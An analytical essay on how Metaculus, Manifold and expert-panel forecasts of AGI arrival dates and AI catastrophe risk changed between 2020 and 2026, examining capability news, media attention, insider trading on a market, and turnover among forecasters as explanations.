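Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, both from 2020. The easier one, usually called weak AGI, requires a "weakly general" system that can pass for human in a written conversation, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the mathematics part of a US college admission test, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one, usually called strong AGI, requires a system that can pass for human through two hours of questions from judges trying to expose it, score highly on academic and programming tests, and assemble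 a model car from instructions.

| Date of reading | Median date for weak AGI | Median date for strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| During 2020 | – | About 50 years away |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Probably March or early April 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | A little over two years away | About ten years away |
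| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| About early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| June 2026 | – | February 2033 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Several of the early figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which compares forecasts from spring 2023 with those from a year earlier. The 20 April figures come from a reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022). Most of the strong AGI dates since 2025 come from copies of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

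The weak AGI date moved from 2050 to 2032 in the first eight months of 2020, during which GPT-3 was released. Only about 20 people had answered the question early that year, so a handful of newcomers could have caused most of the change. By October 2021, the date had drifted 15 years further into the future. A commenter on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4 announcement. That would also be a response to news about capabilities, since the lack of a successor is a reason to expect slower progress.

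The clearest reaction came in April 2022. Within about two weeks, OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E 2, Google presented the language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that companies could train better models with the same computing power. By 12 April, the forecast date for weak AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. It then moved to 2033, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), which called the change the sharpest correction in the question's history. The post described the size of the change as puzzling, because forecasters had halved the time remaining until weak AGI, from about 20 years to 10, though the past decade had seen four or five developments that seemed just as exciting.

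At least one forecaster, commenting on an essay by Jotto999, described moving their AGI forecast from 2034 to 2026 on the news of Gato, a DeepMind model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. The crowd's forecast had been 2042 when theirs was 2034. The commenter also tends to defer somewhat to the crowd, and through such deference one person's reaction to a model can spread to others.

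Not all of the April drop came from forecasters revising their dates, however. Leong's readers noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and one asked how much of the drop came from newcomers with earlier dates. In a plot of the strong AGI forecasts, the long decline also seems to begin around December 2021, before any of the three releases, although the data are too noisy to identify the month.

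The forecast date for strong AGI moved about seven more years earlier between October 2022 and the publication of Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), ten days after GPT-4 appeared. The decline was so steep that people began to extrapolate it. A straight line fitted to all the strong AGI forecasts up to that point showed the date moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year, which implied AGI in October 2025. Fitting only the forecasts since the start of 2022 gave a rate of 16 years per calendar year and an AGI date of 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed and the question is still open.

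After spring 2023 the forecast dates stopped getting earlier. Every known reading since then puts weak AGI two to three years away, including the median of December 2026 in a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. The strong AGI date moved almost three years later between early 2025 and June 2026, while companies were releasing increasingly capable agents. The robotics requirement may be part of the reason, because better programming agents do little to help a robot assemble a model car. By December 2026 the date had returned to April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. We have no equally recent reading of the catastrophe questions, so it is too early to tell whether those forecasts moved as well.

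The earlier decline also occurred outside Metaculus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys and models of computing power had moved towards earlier dates too. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier within a year, to 2047.

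### Is earlier AGI more dangerous?

Metaculus' question on this began as a forum thread. elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if AGI arrived in each of several periods. The author is Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who thought the overall chance was about 50% and divided the good outcomes into three groups:

- In 10% of all cases, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy. The arrival date hardly matters here.
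- In another 20%, researchers manage it mainly through hard technical work. More time probably helps, partly because the field of AI safety can grow.
- In the last 20%, they also need governments or companies to slow development down. More time might bring more warning signs, but the companies in the lead by then might also care less about safety.

Lifland concluded that the date matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", but the Metaculus crowd thinks it matters much more. The table compares Lifland's estimates with two readings of the resulting Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), which uses the strong definition of AGI.

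| AGI arrives in | Lifland, September 2022 | Metaculus, early 2025 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 29% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 45% | 8% | 15% |

In early 2025 the crowd considered AGI in the late 2020s about six times as dangerous as AGI after 2060. By November the ratio was closer to three, because the crowd's estimate of the risk from a late arrival had nearly doubled. The ratio in Lifland's forecasts was only 1.3.

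These answers don't show that forecasters think delay would make a given system safer. AGI arriving in 2028 would suggest that it was easy to build and that several companies were close behind. A forecaster could give a high risk for 2028 for those reasons, even if they expected extra years of safety research to achieve little.

### A worked example

The law of total probability combines the two sets of forecasts:

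Total risk = the sum, over all periods, of P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe if AGI arrives then)

Lifland did this calculation in 2022, using a 1% chance of AGI before 2025 (with a risk of 65%) and chances of 8%, 28%, 25% and 38% for the periods in the table above. The total was 50.45%, which agrees with the overall guess of about 50%.

To isolate the effect of changing dates, we can hold the risk for each period at its early 2025 value and change only the chance that AGI arrives in that period. Metaculus gives quartiles, the dates by which the crowd gives AGI a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. In April 2022 these were 2032, 2045 and 2067. In early 2025 they were October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038. In the table, we spread each quarter of the probability evenly between neighbouring quartiles, and the last quarter evenly up to 2100.

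| AGI arrives in | Risk if it does | Chance, April 2022 | Chance, early 2025 | Chance, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 or earlier | 50% | 19% | 48% | 30% |
| 2030–2039 | 29% | 21% | 28% | 41% |
| 2040–2059 | 12% | 27% | 8% | 12% |
| 2060 or later | 8% | 33% | 16% | 17% |
| **Total risk** | | **21%** | **34%** | **30%** |

For April 2022, for example, the total risk is 0.50 × 19% + 0.29 × 21% + 0.12 × 27% + 0.08 × 33%, or about 21%. The people who answer the question on arrival dates are probably unusually worried, so only the changes in the total are useful here. The shift to earlier arrival dates raises the total by 60% between April 2022 and early 2025, and the shift back to later dates then lowers it by 14%.

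The result depends heavily on how much more dangerous forecasters think AGI would be if it arrived early. Using Lifland's risk estimates for each arrival period, the same change in forecast AGI dates between April 2022 and early 2025 raises the total risk only from 51% to 55%.

### Did the catastrophe forecasts follow the dates?

Between June 2022 and September 2023, both forecasts moved in the expected direction. The strong AGI date moved earlier, and the Metaculus prediction for an AI catastrophe roughly doubled, or rose by perhaps 60% before extremising. That matches the increase in the worked example, most of which should have happened by spring 2023, when the median date was already 2031. The match is partly luck, because the example starts in April 2022 and uses one crowd's risk estimates from 2025. The example still shows that earlier AGI dates could have caused the whole rise if forecasters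 thought the date mattered as much as the Metaculus crowd does, but very little of it if most of them shared Lifland's view.

Before June 2022, news of AI capabilities explains the catastrophe forecasts poorly. Over 2021 the forecast dates for AGI drifted later, but the forecast for near-extinction from AI seems to have risen. In April 2022 the date for strong AGI suddenly moved about 12 years closer, yet two months later the near-extinction forecast was at its lowest recorded value. Similarly, GPT-3 brought the date for weak AGI much closer but produced no visible jump in the forecast risk.

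Slow updating could explain some of this, because the catastrophe questions received far fewer forecasts than the AGI questions. If so, the rise by September 2023 might include a late response to news from the previous spring. This is hard to rule out with so few readings, but a response that could come at any time within 15 months is also hard to distinguish from no response.

In 2025 and 2026, the risk forecasts mostly moved in the direction implied by changes in the forecast arrival dates, but by different amounts. Between early 2025 and June 2026, the later arrival dates should have lowered the risk by 14%, but the implied chance of an AI catastrophe fell by 33% and the chance of near-extinction by 60%. To account for the rest, forecasters would have had to cut the risk for every arrival period by about 23% for catastrophe and 54% for near-extinction.

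### Possible reasons for the mismatch

Forecasters may have come to think that AGI would be less dangerous whenever it arrives. The best evidence is will_aldred's question on extinction within five years of AGI, where the forecast fell from 7% to 2% during 2025. But the forecast risks by arrival date stayed level or rose over almost the same months, using the same definition of AGI. Both results make sense if forecasters still thought early AGI might well cause an existential catastrophe, but one that most people would survive. The steep fall in lethality fits this explanation too, but the explanation can't account for the fall in the AI share, which doesn't depend on lethality.

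The risk estimates for different AGI arrival dates may also be outdated. The November 2025 copy of Metaculus' question still lists a 50% risk if AGI arrives before the end of 2024. If few people update their forecasts on this question, the estimates could stay level while opinion elsewhere on the site changes.

Another possibility is that forecasters who had feared the first capable systems became less worried because hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots by 2025 without any catastrophe. This would explain why forecast risk fell as AI improved, but the timing fits poorly. Experience accumulates gradually, whereas forecast lethality fell by more than half in about six months, after chatbots had been in wide use for more than two years. The Manifold traders who bet on AI accidents did not become less worried in 2025 either.

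A third explanation is that the definitions of AGI became easier to meet, but the systems that could meet them did not become more dangerous. Metaculus set its tests in 2020, and companies have since built models that do very well at exams and programming problems. In April 2022, one of Leong's readers pointed out that AI could already almost do the four tasks for weak AGI, and that a system able to do all four would still be far from automating all human work. A forecaster could therefore move the AGI date from 2042 to 2032 without expecting dangerous AI any sooner. This would explain why the near-extinction forecast did not rise that spring.

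Sarma and colleagues show how much forecasts depend on the definition used. In the survey of AI researchers, the date for full automation of labour came forward by 48 years but was still 2116, while the date for AI outperforming humans at every task came forward by 13 years. Different wordings of the same definition can shift estimates by another 10 to 15 years.

The strong definition can also mislead in the other direction. A system that does AI research better than any human but can't assemble a model car wouldn't count as AGI on Metaculus, though it might be extremely dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) places the risk mainly in superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than humans. In November 2025 the Metaculus crowd expected the first superintelligence about 29 months after weak AGI. Added to the weak AGI date of October 2027, this gives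 early 2030, two years before the strong AGI date forecast at about the same time. Adding medians is a rough method, but the result suggests that many forecasters don't think the danger begins with strong AGI.

Forecasters may also have expected the progress that occurred, in which case even impressive models gave them no reason to change their forecasts. By spring 2023 the crowd had moved its forecast for strong AGI to 2031, and it may have seen the reasoning models and agents of the following years as roughly on schedule. That would explain why the forecast dates stayed level, but not why the estimated risk fell.

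The questions also have different forecasters. About 1,900 people have answered the question on strong AGI and fewer than 500 have answered the one on the AI share, so the larger group might change its mind without any change in the smaller group's forecasts.

### Forecasts that assume faster progress

Some researchers ask the same people about risk under different assumptions about progress, which avoids comparing separate crowds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey of the institute's expert panel, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined much as on Metaculus, under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

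| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules.

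The median expert also attributed a larger share of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid (about 67%) than if it is slow (about 30%). On Metaculus, AI's share that June was 25%, below even the slow scenario, because forecasters there gave other catastrophes much higher chances than the experts did. Their 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe was close to the experts' figure for rapid progress, so the low share doesn't show that they expected very slow progress.

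According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique of an earlier report from the panel, even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If so, the fivefold difference is between a world with advanced AI and one with even more advanced AI, and a world in which progress stalled might be safer than either.

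Forecasters also connect capability with risk for narrower dangers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reach several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

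Language models also forecast higher risk when they assume faster AI progress. For its dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute takes the median forecast of four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 10 September 2026, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. Each model also predicted the best score that any AI would have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their risk estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, a large effect for a score only mildly higher than expected. The differences between models were larger still, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with the experts is not independent evidence.

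The expert panel's answers suggest that later AGI dates explain more of the decline in 2025 and 2026 than the worked example suggests. The experts put the risk by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If the chance of rapid progress equals the chance of strong AGI before 2030, which fell from 48% to 30%, and progress is otherwise slow, the total risk falls from 5.8% to 4.4%, or by about a quarter. Later AGI dates could then explain most of the one-third fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, but not the fall in lethality. This estimate is close to an upper limit because it ignores everything between slow and rapid progress.

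## Whether the forecasts followed media attention

News of AI capabilities doesn't explain some of the forecasts well. For example, the forecast for near-extinction was at a record low two months after the AI releases of April 2022. The risk forecasts may rise when the danger of AI is in the news and fall when coverage declines, even if forecasters have learned nothing new about the danger.

### How attention can move a forecast

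News coverage can remind people to update their forecasts. Someone who last forecast in 2020 might read about AI extinction, return to Metaculus and enter a new number, which may reflect what they have believed for years. If 26 of a question's 400 forecasters did this, they would hold half the weight in the combined forecast.

The effect of such a burst can last, because the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody else forecasts for a year, the 26 keep their half of the weight. Once another 26 forecasts arrive, the share of the first 26 drops to about a quarter. The question on the AI share gained about 100 forecasters between September 2024 and June 2026, or roughly five a month. At that pace, it would take five months to gain 26 new forecasters, though updates by existing forecasters would shorten this. Coverage in 2023 could therefore have kept the forecasts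 high well into 2024.

Coverage also makes a danger easier to picture, and people tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies two ideas from social science to warnings about AI. In an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. In an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a belief and copy them instead of relying on their own judgment. Both can start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, but they can also spread true claims, so a cascade of worry isn't evidence that the worry is mistaken.

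### When a warning is evidence

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by the next day.

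Forecasters can reasonably raise their estimates after a warning like this. The size of the increase should depend on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real, not on how many views it got. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks insiders would be twice as likely to speak out if a catastrophe were coming. The odds become 2 to 9, and the forecast rises to about 18%.

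Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed Coxon's account. If the forecaster treats all three as independent witnesses, the odds double three times, to 8 to 9, and the forecast reaches 47%. But colleagues at one company have mostly seen the same evidence, so the justified figure is probably much closer to 18%. It is easy to count the same evidence more than once during a surge of attention, when people hear the same warning from many sources.

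The speaker's motives matter too. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a public relations blunder or fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon's warning is less open to that suspicion because he gave up his job. Forecasters also learn more from someone who has changed their mind than from someone repeating an old view. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, had already put the risk at 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had long been more moderate. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

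A surge of attention could even justify a lower forecast, if forecasters expect the political reaction to produce effective rules. Within about two days of Coxon's post, US Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

### Attention peaks and the readings

The ideal measure of attention would be a monthly count of news stories or searches about AI extinction since 2018. A count of all AI stories would be misleading because it would mix excitement about chatbots with fear of extinction. Lichtenberg points out that AI was still "mostly a story of astonishment" when Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

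For the later years, the view counts of three resignation posts give a rough scale:

| Warning | Views on X | Metaculus forecasts before | Metaculus forecasts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | 6.1 million | Near-extinction from AI roughly 9% (2023 to early 2024) | Near-extinction from AI 7.5% (October 2024) |
| February 2026: Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | About 1 million in two days | AI share 27%, lethality 30% (late October 2025) | AI share 25%, lethality 30% (June 2026) |
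| September 2026: Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Over 110 million | AI share 25%, lethality 30% (June 2026) | None known |

The forecasts didn't visibly rise after either of the first two warnings. The readings could have missed a brief jump, but a burst of worried forecasts after Sharma's post should still have had much of its weight four months later. General hostility to AI doesn't seem to have raised the forecasts either. Polls found that American opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, but the forecasts for AI share and lethality in June were almost the same as the previous October.

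Media attention explains the early years better. GPT-3 was a large advance in 2020, but OpenAI at first let only approved users try it, and most of the public probably never heard of it. The forecast date for weak AGI moved much closer that year, but the rounded forecast for human extinction from any cause did not change. The pattern was similar in April 2022, when two of the three main announcements, PaLM and Chinchilla, interested mainly specialists. People who followed AI closely changed their AGI dates, but nothing in the general news prompted them to revisit the catastrophe questions.

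The 2023 letters are the opposite case, with heavy coverage and no new model, but the Metaculus readings can't separate their effect from GPT-4's. The pause letter came too soon after GPT-4, and there is no reading from the eleven weeks between GPT-4 and the extinction statement. The doubling between June 2022 and September 2023 is therefore consistent with forecasts following media attention, but it isn't specific evidence that they did. The Manifold price appeared stable after the extinction statement, which is weak evidence that they didn't.

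Fading interest explains the later fall less well. If worry had peaked with the 2023 letters and then worn off, the AI share should have drifted down, but it rose from 35% in September 2024 to 40% in February 2025. A small movement in autumn 2025 does fit the attention explanation. Yudkowsky published a widely discussed book that September arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and the lethality forecast rose from 22% in August to 30% in late October, though the AI share hardly changed. Only about 300 people were forecasting on the lethality question, so roughly 17 new forecasts could have caused the rise.

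The long-term prices on Manifold's extinction markets barely changed between early 2025 and June 2026, despite Sharma's resignation and the turn in public opinion. If these markets behave like opinion polls, as scrooge mcduck thinks, they should be especially sensitive to publicity.

### The market that anticipated the extinction statement

Comparing forecasts before and after an announcement works only if the forecasters didn't know it was coming. Many forecasters knew that the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 was coming.

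On 20 May Quinesweeper, a Manifold user with inside knowledge, opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders with no reason to expect one pushed the May price from 50% to 10%. A regular user, firstuserhere, bought Yes, and the next day Quinesweeper did too. Some traders suspected insider trading, while others feared that Quinesweeper planned to buy Yes and then resolve the market dishonestly.

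The Center for AI Safety asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because the center was still collecting signatures and preparing for the press. Quinesweeper sold his shares and the price dipped. On 23 May another user, Hyperion, who had seen the statement, its signatories and the release date, told two friends. All three bought heavily. Traders who disagreed bet the price back down, and the trading put the market on Manifold's front page.

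Manifold declined to delete the market. Quinesweeper hid comments, removed it from public lists and changed his username, all of which made people more curious. Some insiders then filled the comments with jokes and copied text, which persuaded a few traders that the high price was a joke.

The site's top trader, Jack, misjudged the date despite being 95% sure that somebody had inside information. The suspected insiders were buying Yes at up to 90% in the June and July markets, but in the May market they mostly stopped at 30% or 40%. Jack took this to mean the timing was uncertain, put the chance of a statement by the end of May at 55%, and lost a good deal of mana betting against it.

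On the last morning the price was still only 59%. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who had signed the statement and heard a rumor about the release time, stayed up refreshing the web page. She bought Yes as soon as the statement appeared and raised the price to 92% at 10:06. The Center announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

Several traders had been certain of the statement for a week, although the price alone would make it look like a surprise. Before-and-after comparisons of extinction forecasts have the same problem. Signatories already held the opinion they were signing, and those who also forecast on Metaculus could have updated as soon as they learned who else would sign. If the statement moved a forecast by six percentage points in total, and four of those came in the ten days before publication, comparing readings from 29 and 31 May would show only the other two.

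Starting the comparison earlier would include more unrelated news. A window that starts in early May includes Hinton's departure from Google, and one that starts in early March also includes the release of GPT-4. Hyperion later wrote that "many AI markets on Manifold are heavily insider traded", so the extinction statement was probably not the only case of insider trading.

### September 2026

Coxon's resignation should be a better test than the 2023 letters because it drew a much larger reaction than similar warnings had. According to Lichtenberg, it was at least the fifth prominent departure or joint statement over safety since 2023. Leike made nearly the same complaint about OpenAI in 2024, but reached an audience about one eighteenth the size.

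The surge also contained little new information for people who already followed the subject. Metaculus forecasters had been answering questions about the odds of extinction from AI for eight years when millions of people learned that AI researchers discuss them. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence may have been new to some forecasters. A large jump in their forecasts within days would therefore suggest that they were responding to media attention, although Christiano's change of view would justify some increase.

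No known Metaculus or Manifold forecasts on the catastrophe or extinction questions date from September 2026 or later. Hubinger's estimate for one decade was below the 14% that Dillard's Manifold market gave in June for the rest of the century. But it was about four times the 2.6% implied by the latest Metaculus forecasts, which cover a less strict outcome.

One related Metaculus forecast, the median date for strong AGI, was recorded both before and after the publicity. It moved almost three years closer between June and December. Publicity could have brought worried people back to that question, but progress in AI over those six months would explain the change at least as well.

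The closest substitute for a crowd forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by language models. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, the models' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the figure from the institute's human experts in May and June. This gap doesn't measure the surge, because the models' probability for a catastrophe from any cause was also about twice the experts' (8.5% against 4.2%). Language models that draw on current news could also be influenced in the same way as people, because they would find the same warning in many articles.

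In *The problem with P(doom)*, a column finished by 23 September, Harford (2026) reports the dashboard's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as under 5%, but gives the same 8.5% for all causes. If both figures are right, the AI forecast fell from 6% while extinction was still in the headlines. But he may have rounded or misread the 6%, so the column is at most evidence that the models' forecasts did not jump.

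Estimates can also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, first quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. The date may come from Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over a decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. A trader who used the misquoted figure in one of Manifold's 2030 markets would be assuming more than twice that risk.

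### Do the probabilities carry any evidence?

The surge also led critics to argue against giving such odds at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Most people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher will still assume it is an expert estimate. Axios notes that inside an AI company the same figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

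Shendruk calls these estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Hinton seems to agree about his own figure. Scribner reports that he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

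When people err in different directions, combining their forecasts partly cancels out the errors, so Shendruk's view that combining many baseless numbers only produces a single baseless number is too strong as a general rule. But combining forecasts does not remove an error that everyone shares, and a frightening story that everyone reads is a likely source of shared error.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) accepts that there is no historical frequency to work from, but says researchers can still study how a catastrophe might happen, test parts of the process and collect expert judgments. He adds that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and which observations would change it. A crowd median doesn't meet that standard because it comes without reasons. If the median is recorded often, though, researchers can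 at least see which events were followed by a change.

If forecasters always exaggerate the risk by the same factor, the forecast is too high but its proportional changes are unaffected, as with the bias in Manifold's prices. But if they exaggerate more when AI danger is in the news, a rise in the forecast may reflect only the coverage.

Forecasts of other risks offer a partial check. A general change in mood should have affected the forecasts for every risk, but between late 2024 and August 2025 lethality fell steeply only for AI. Something specific to AI had changed, whether people's opinions or who was answering.

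Harford describes a way to connect such forecasts to evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them predict something measurable by a deadline and waiting for the result. This is little use for human extinction, but it can be applied to AI accidents that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, which may also provide evidence about larger disasters. If forecasters who predict these smaller accidents accurately also raise or lower their catastrophe forecasts, there is more reason to take that change seriously.

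## Whether new forecasters moved the numbers

A crowd forecast can also move because different people are answering. Between autumn 2024 and June 2026, about 100 people joined each of the two main AI questions on Metaculus, enough to account for the whole fall in both forecasts without anybody changing their mind. But they may not have caused it, since one of the sharpest drops came when almost nobody new had joined. Newcomers are a less convincing explanation for the rise between 2022 and 2023.

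### How many newcomers would it take?

In October 2024, the lethality question on Metaculus had 226 forecasters and a median of 68%. By June 2026, it had 329 forecasters and a median of 30%. If every forecast counts equally and none of the original 226 people revised or withdrew, at least 165 people must have been at 30% or lower, because the median of 329 forecasts is the 165th from the bottom.

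Some of the original forecasters were already at 30% or below. The October copy doesn't show the spread of forecasts, but Metaculus gave a lower quartile of 13% soon afterwards, when the question had 241 forecasters. If a quarter of the original group was at 13% or below, half was at 68% or below, and the forecasts in between were evenly spread, about 74 people were at 30% or below. The other 91 forecasters at or below 30% would have to come from the 103 newcomers, which is 88% of them, compared with about a third of the original group.

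The newcomers may have needed to supply even more low forecasts than that. Many forecasters on this question are near one end of the scale or the other, so few may have been between 13% and 30%. If none were, the newcomers would have had to supply 108 low forecasts, and only 103 people joined.

Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes turnover a much better explanation. If the newcomers' forecasts are the 103 most recent, they hold 96% of the weight, so the published median is roughly the newcomers' own median. About 52 of them would then have to forecast 30% or lower. If the people with low forecasts all arrived last, 23 would be enough.

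Both of these figures assume that none of the original forecasters came back. If instead one original forecaster returned for every newcomer and entered the same number as before, the newcomers would have only half the weight, and about 69 of them would have to forecast 30% or lower.

The results for the AI share are similar. The number of forecasters on that question rose from 368 to 468, and the median fell from 35% to 25%. The starting lower quartile of 15% in the table is an assumption, based on the copy with 380 forecasters.

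| | Lethality | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 103 | 100 |
| Change in the median | 68% to 30% | 35% to 25% |
| **Newcomers needed at or below the new median:** | | |
| All forecasts count equally | 91 | 96 |
| Recent forecasts count more, and one original forecaster returns per newcomer | 69 | 63 |
| Recent forecasts count more, and no original forecaster returns | 52 | 51 |
| The same, but the low forecasts all come last | 23 | 26 |

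Turnover could therefore explain the whole fall in either forecast if the newcomers were noticeably less worried than the people they joined, though their views would not have to be extreme. On the lethality question, about half of the newcomers would have to be at 30% or below, compared with a third of the original forecasters.

The counts also don't show how many people left, because the total still includes forecasters who withdrew. If 20 of the more worried forecasters had withdrawn from the lethality question, the number of newcomers with low forecasts needed under equal weights would drop from 91 to 81. But some people move their forecasts towards the number shown on the page, so newcomers who saw 68% would probably have entered higher numbers than they would have chosen alone. This makes a large group of low forecasts less likely.

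### What happened between the copies

The forecasts did not fall steadily as people joined. Shorter intervals are therefore a better test of turnover than the whole period.

Metaculus put the AI share at 36.9% with 380 forecasters and at 30% with 384. The middle half of forecasts also moved down, from a range of 15% to 75% to one of 10% to 66.6%. Four newcomers would hold about 10% of the weight. Even if all four had entered numbers close to zero, they would have lowered the median only to about 32%. The forecast had probably reached 40% between the two readings, and from there the four could have lowered it only to about 34%.

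Four newcomers could have caused much of the largest known drop in the AI share, but probably not all of it, and it is unlikely that all four chose the bottom of the scale. Some existing forecasters must have revised, reaffirmed or withdrawn their forecasts. This doesn't prove that opinions changed, because reaffirming a forecast doesn't require a change of mind, but it does suggest that newcomers were not the main cause of the drop. Another 84 people joined after that, and the forecast fell by only five more points.

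This depends on the copies being in the right order, which is likely but not certain. The estimates also assume that forecasts are spread evenly between the quartiles. If many people had entered exactly 30%, a popular round number, four newcomers might just have been enough.

The lethality forecast fell from 68% to 45% while 15 people joined. If all forecasters had equal weight, the newcomers could not have caused this drop alone. With Metaculus's weights, they would hold 41% of the total, and about ten of them would have had to forecast 45% or less to cause it. Roughly 40% of the original group had forecasts that low. If the newcomers had resembled that group, ten or more of the 15 would have forecast 45% or less only about 3% of the time. So either the newcomers were different or existing forecasters also contributed to the drop.

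Forecasters who joined later seem to have had no effect on the forecast. The lethality question gained 25 forecasters between late October 2025 and June 2026, and its forecast was 30% at both dates. If nobody else forecast in those months, the newcomers held more than half the weight in the median by the end, so about half of them must have forecast 30% or less. By then, new forecasters had much the same range of opinions as the people whose recent forecasts already set the median.

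Turnover could explain both the rise and the fall only if the newcomers of 2023 were unusually worried and those of early 2025 unusually calm. Frightening news may have drawn the first group, and the second may have been ordinary Metaculus users who worked through the AI questions once AI had become a normal subject. This is a guess, because nobody has published anything about who joined.

### The rise between 2022 and 2023

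The best evidence for the earlier rise is the Metaculus prediction, which roughly doubled for both an AI catastrophe and near-extinction. New users should affect it less than they affect the community prediction, because it weights people by their track record. According to Tamay, that record typically covers many hundreds of resolved forecasts, and someone who joined after ChatGPT came out had at most ten months to build one before September 2023.

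A wave of worried new users would have raised the community prediction more than the Metaculus prediction, and the known figures fit this pattern. The chance of an AI catastrophe implied by community predictions rose by a factor of about 2.3 between early 2021 and the period after ChatGPT's release. The Metaculus prediction rose by a factor of about 1.5 between February 2021 and September 2023. If newcomers caused all of the difference, they would account for roughly half of the community's proportional rise.

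That estimate is very rough, because the community figures have uncertain dates and the Metaculus formula exaggerates some changes. The difference could also have come from long-standing forecasters who became more worried and returned to the questions, since they, like newcomers, would have gained weight in the community prediction.

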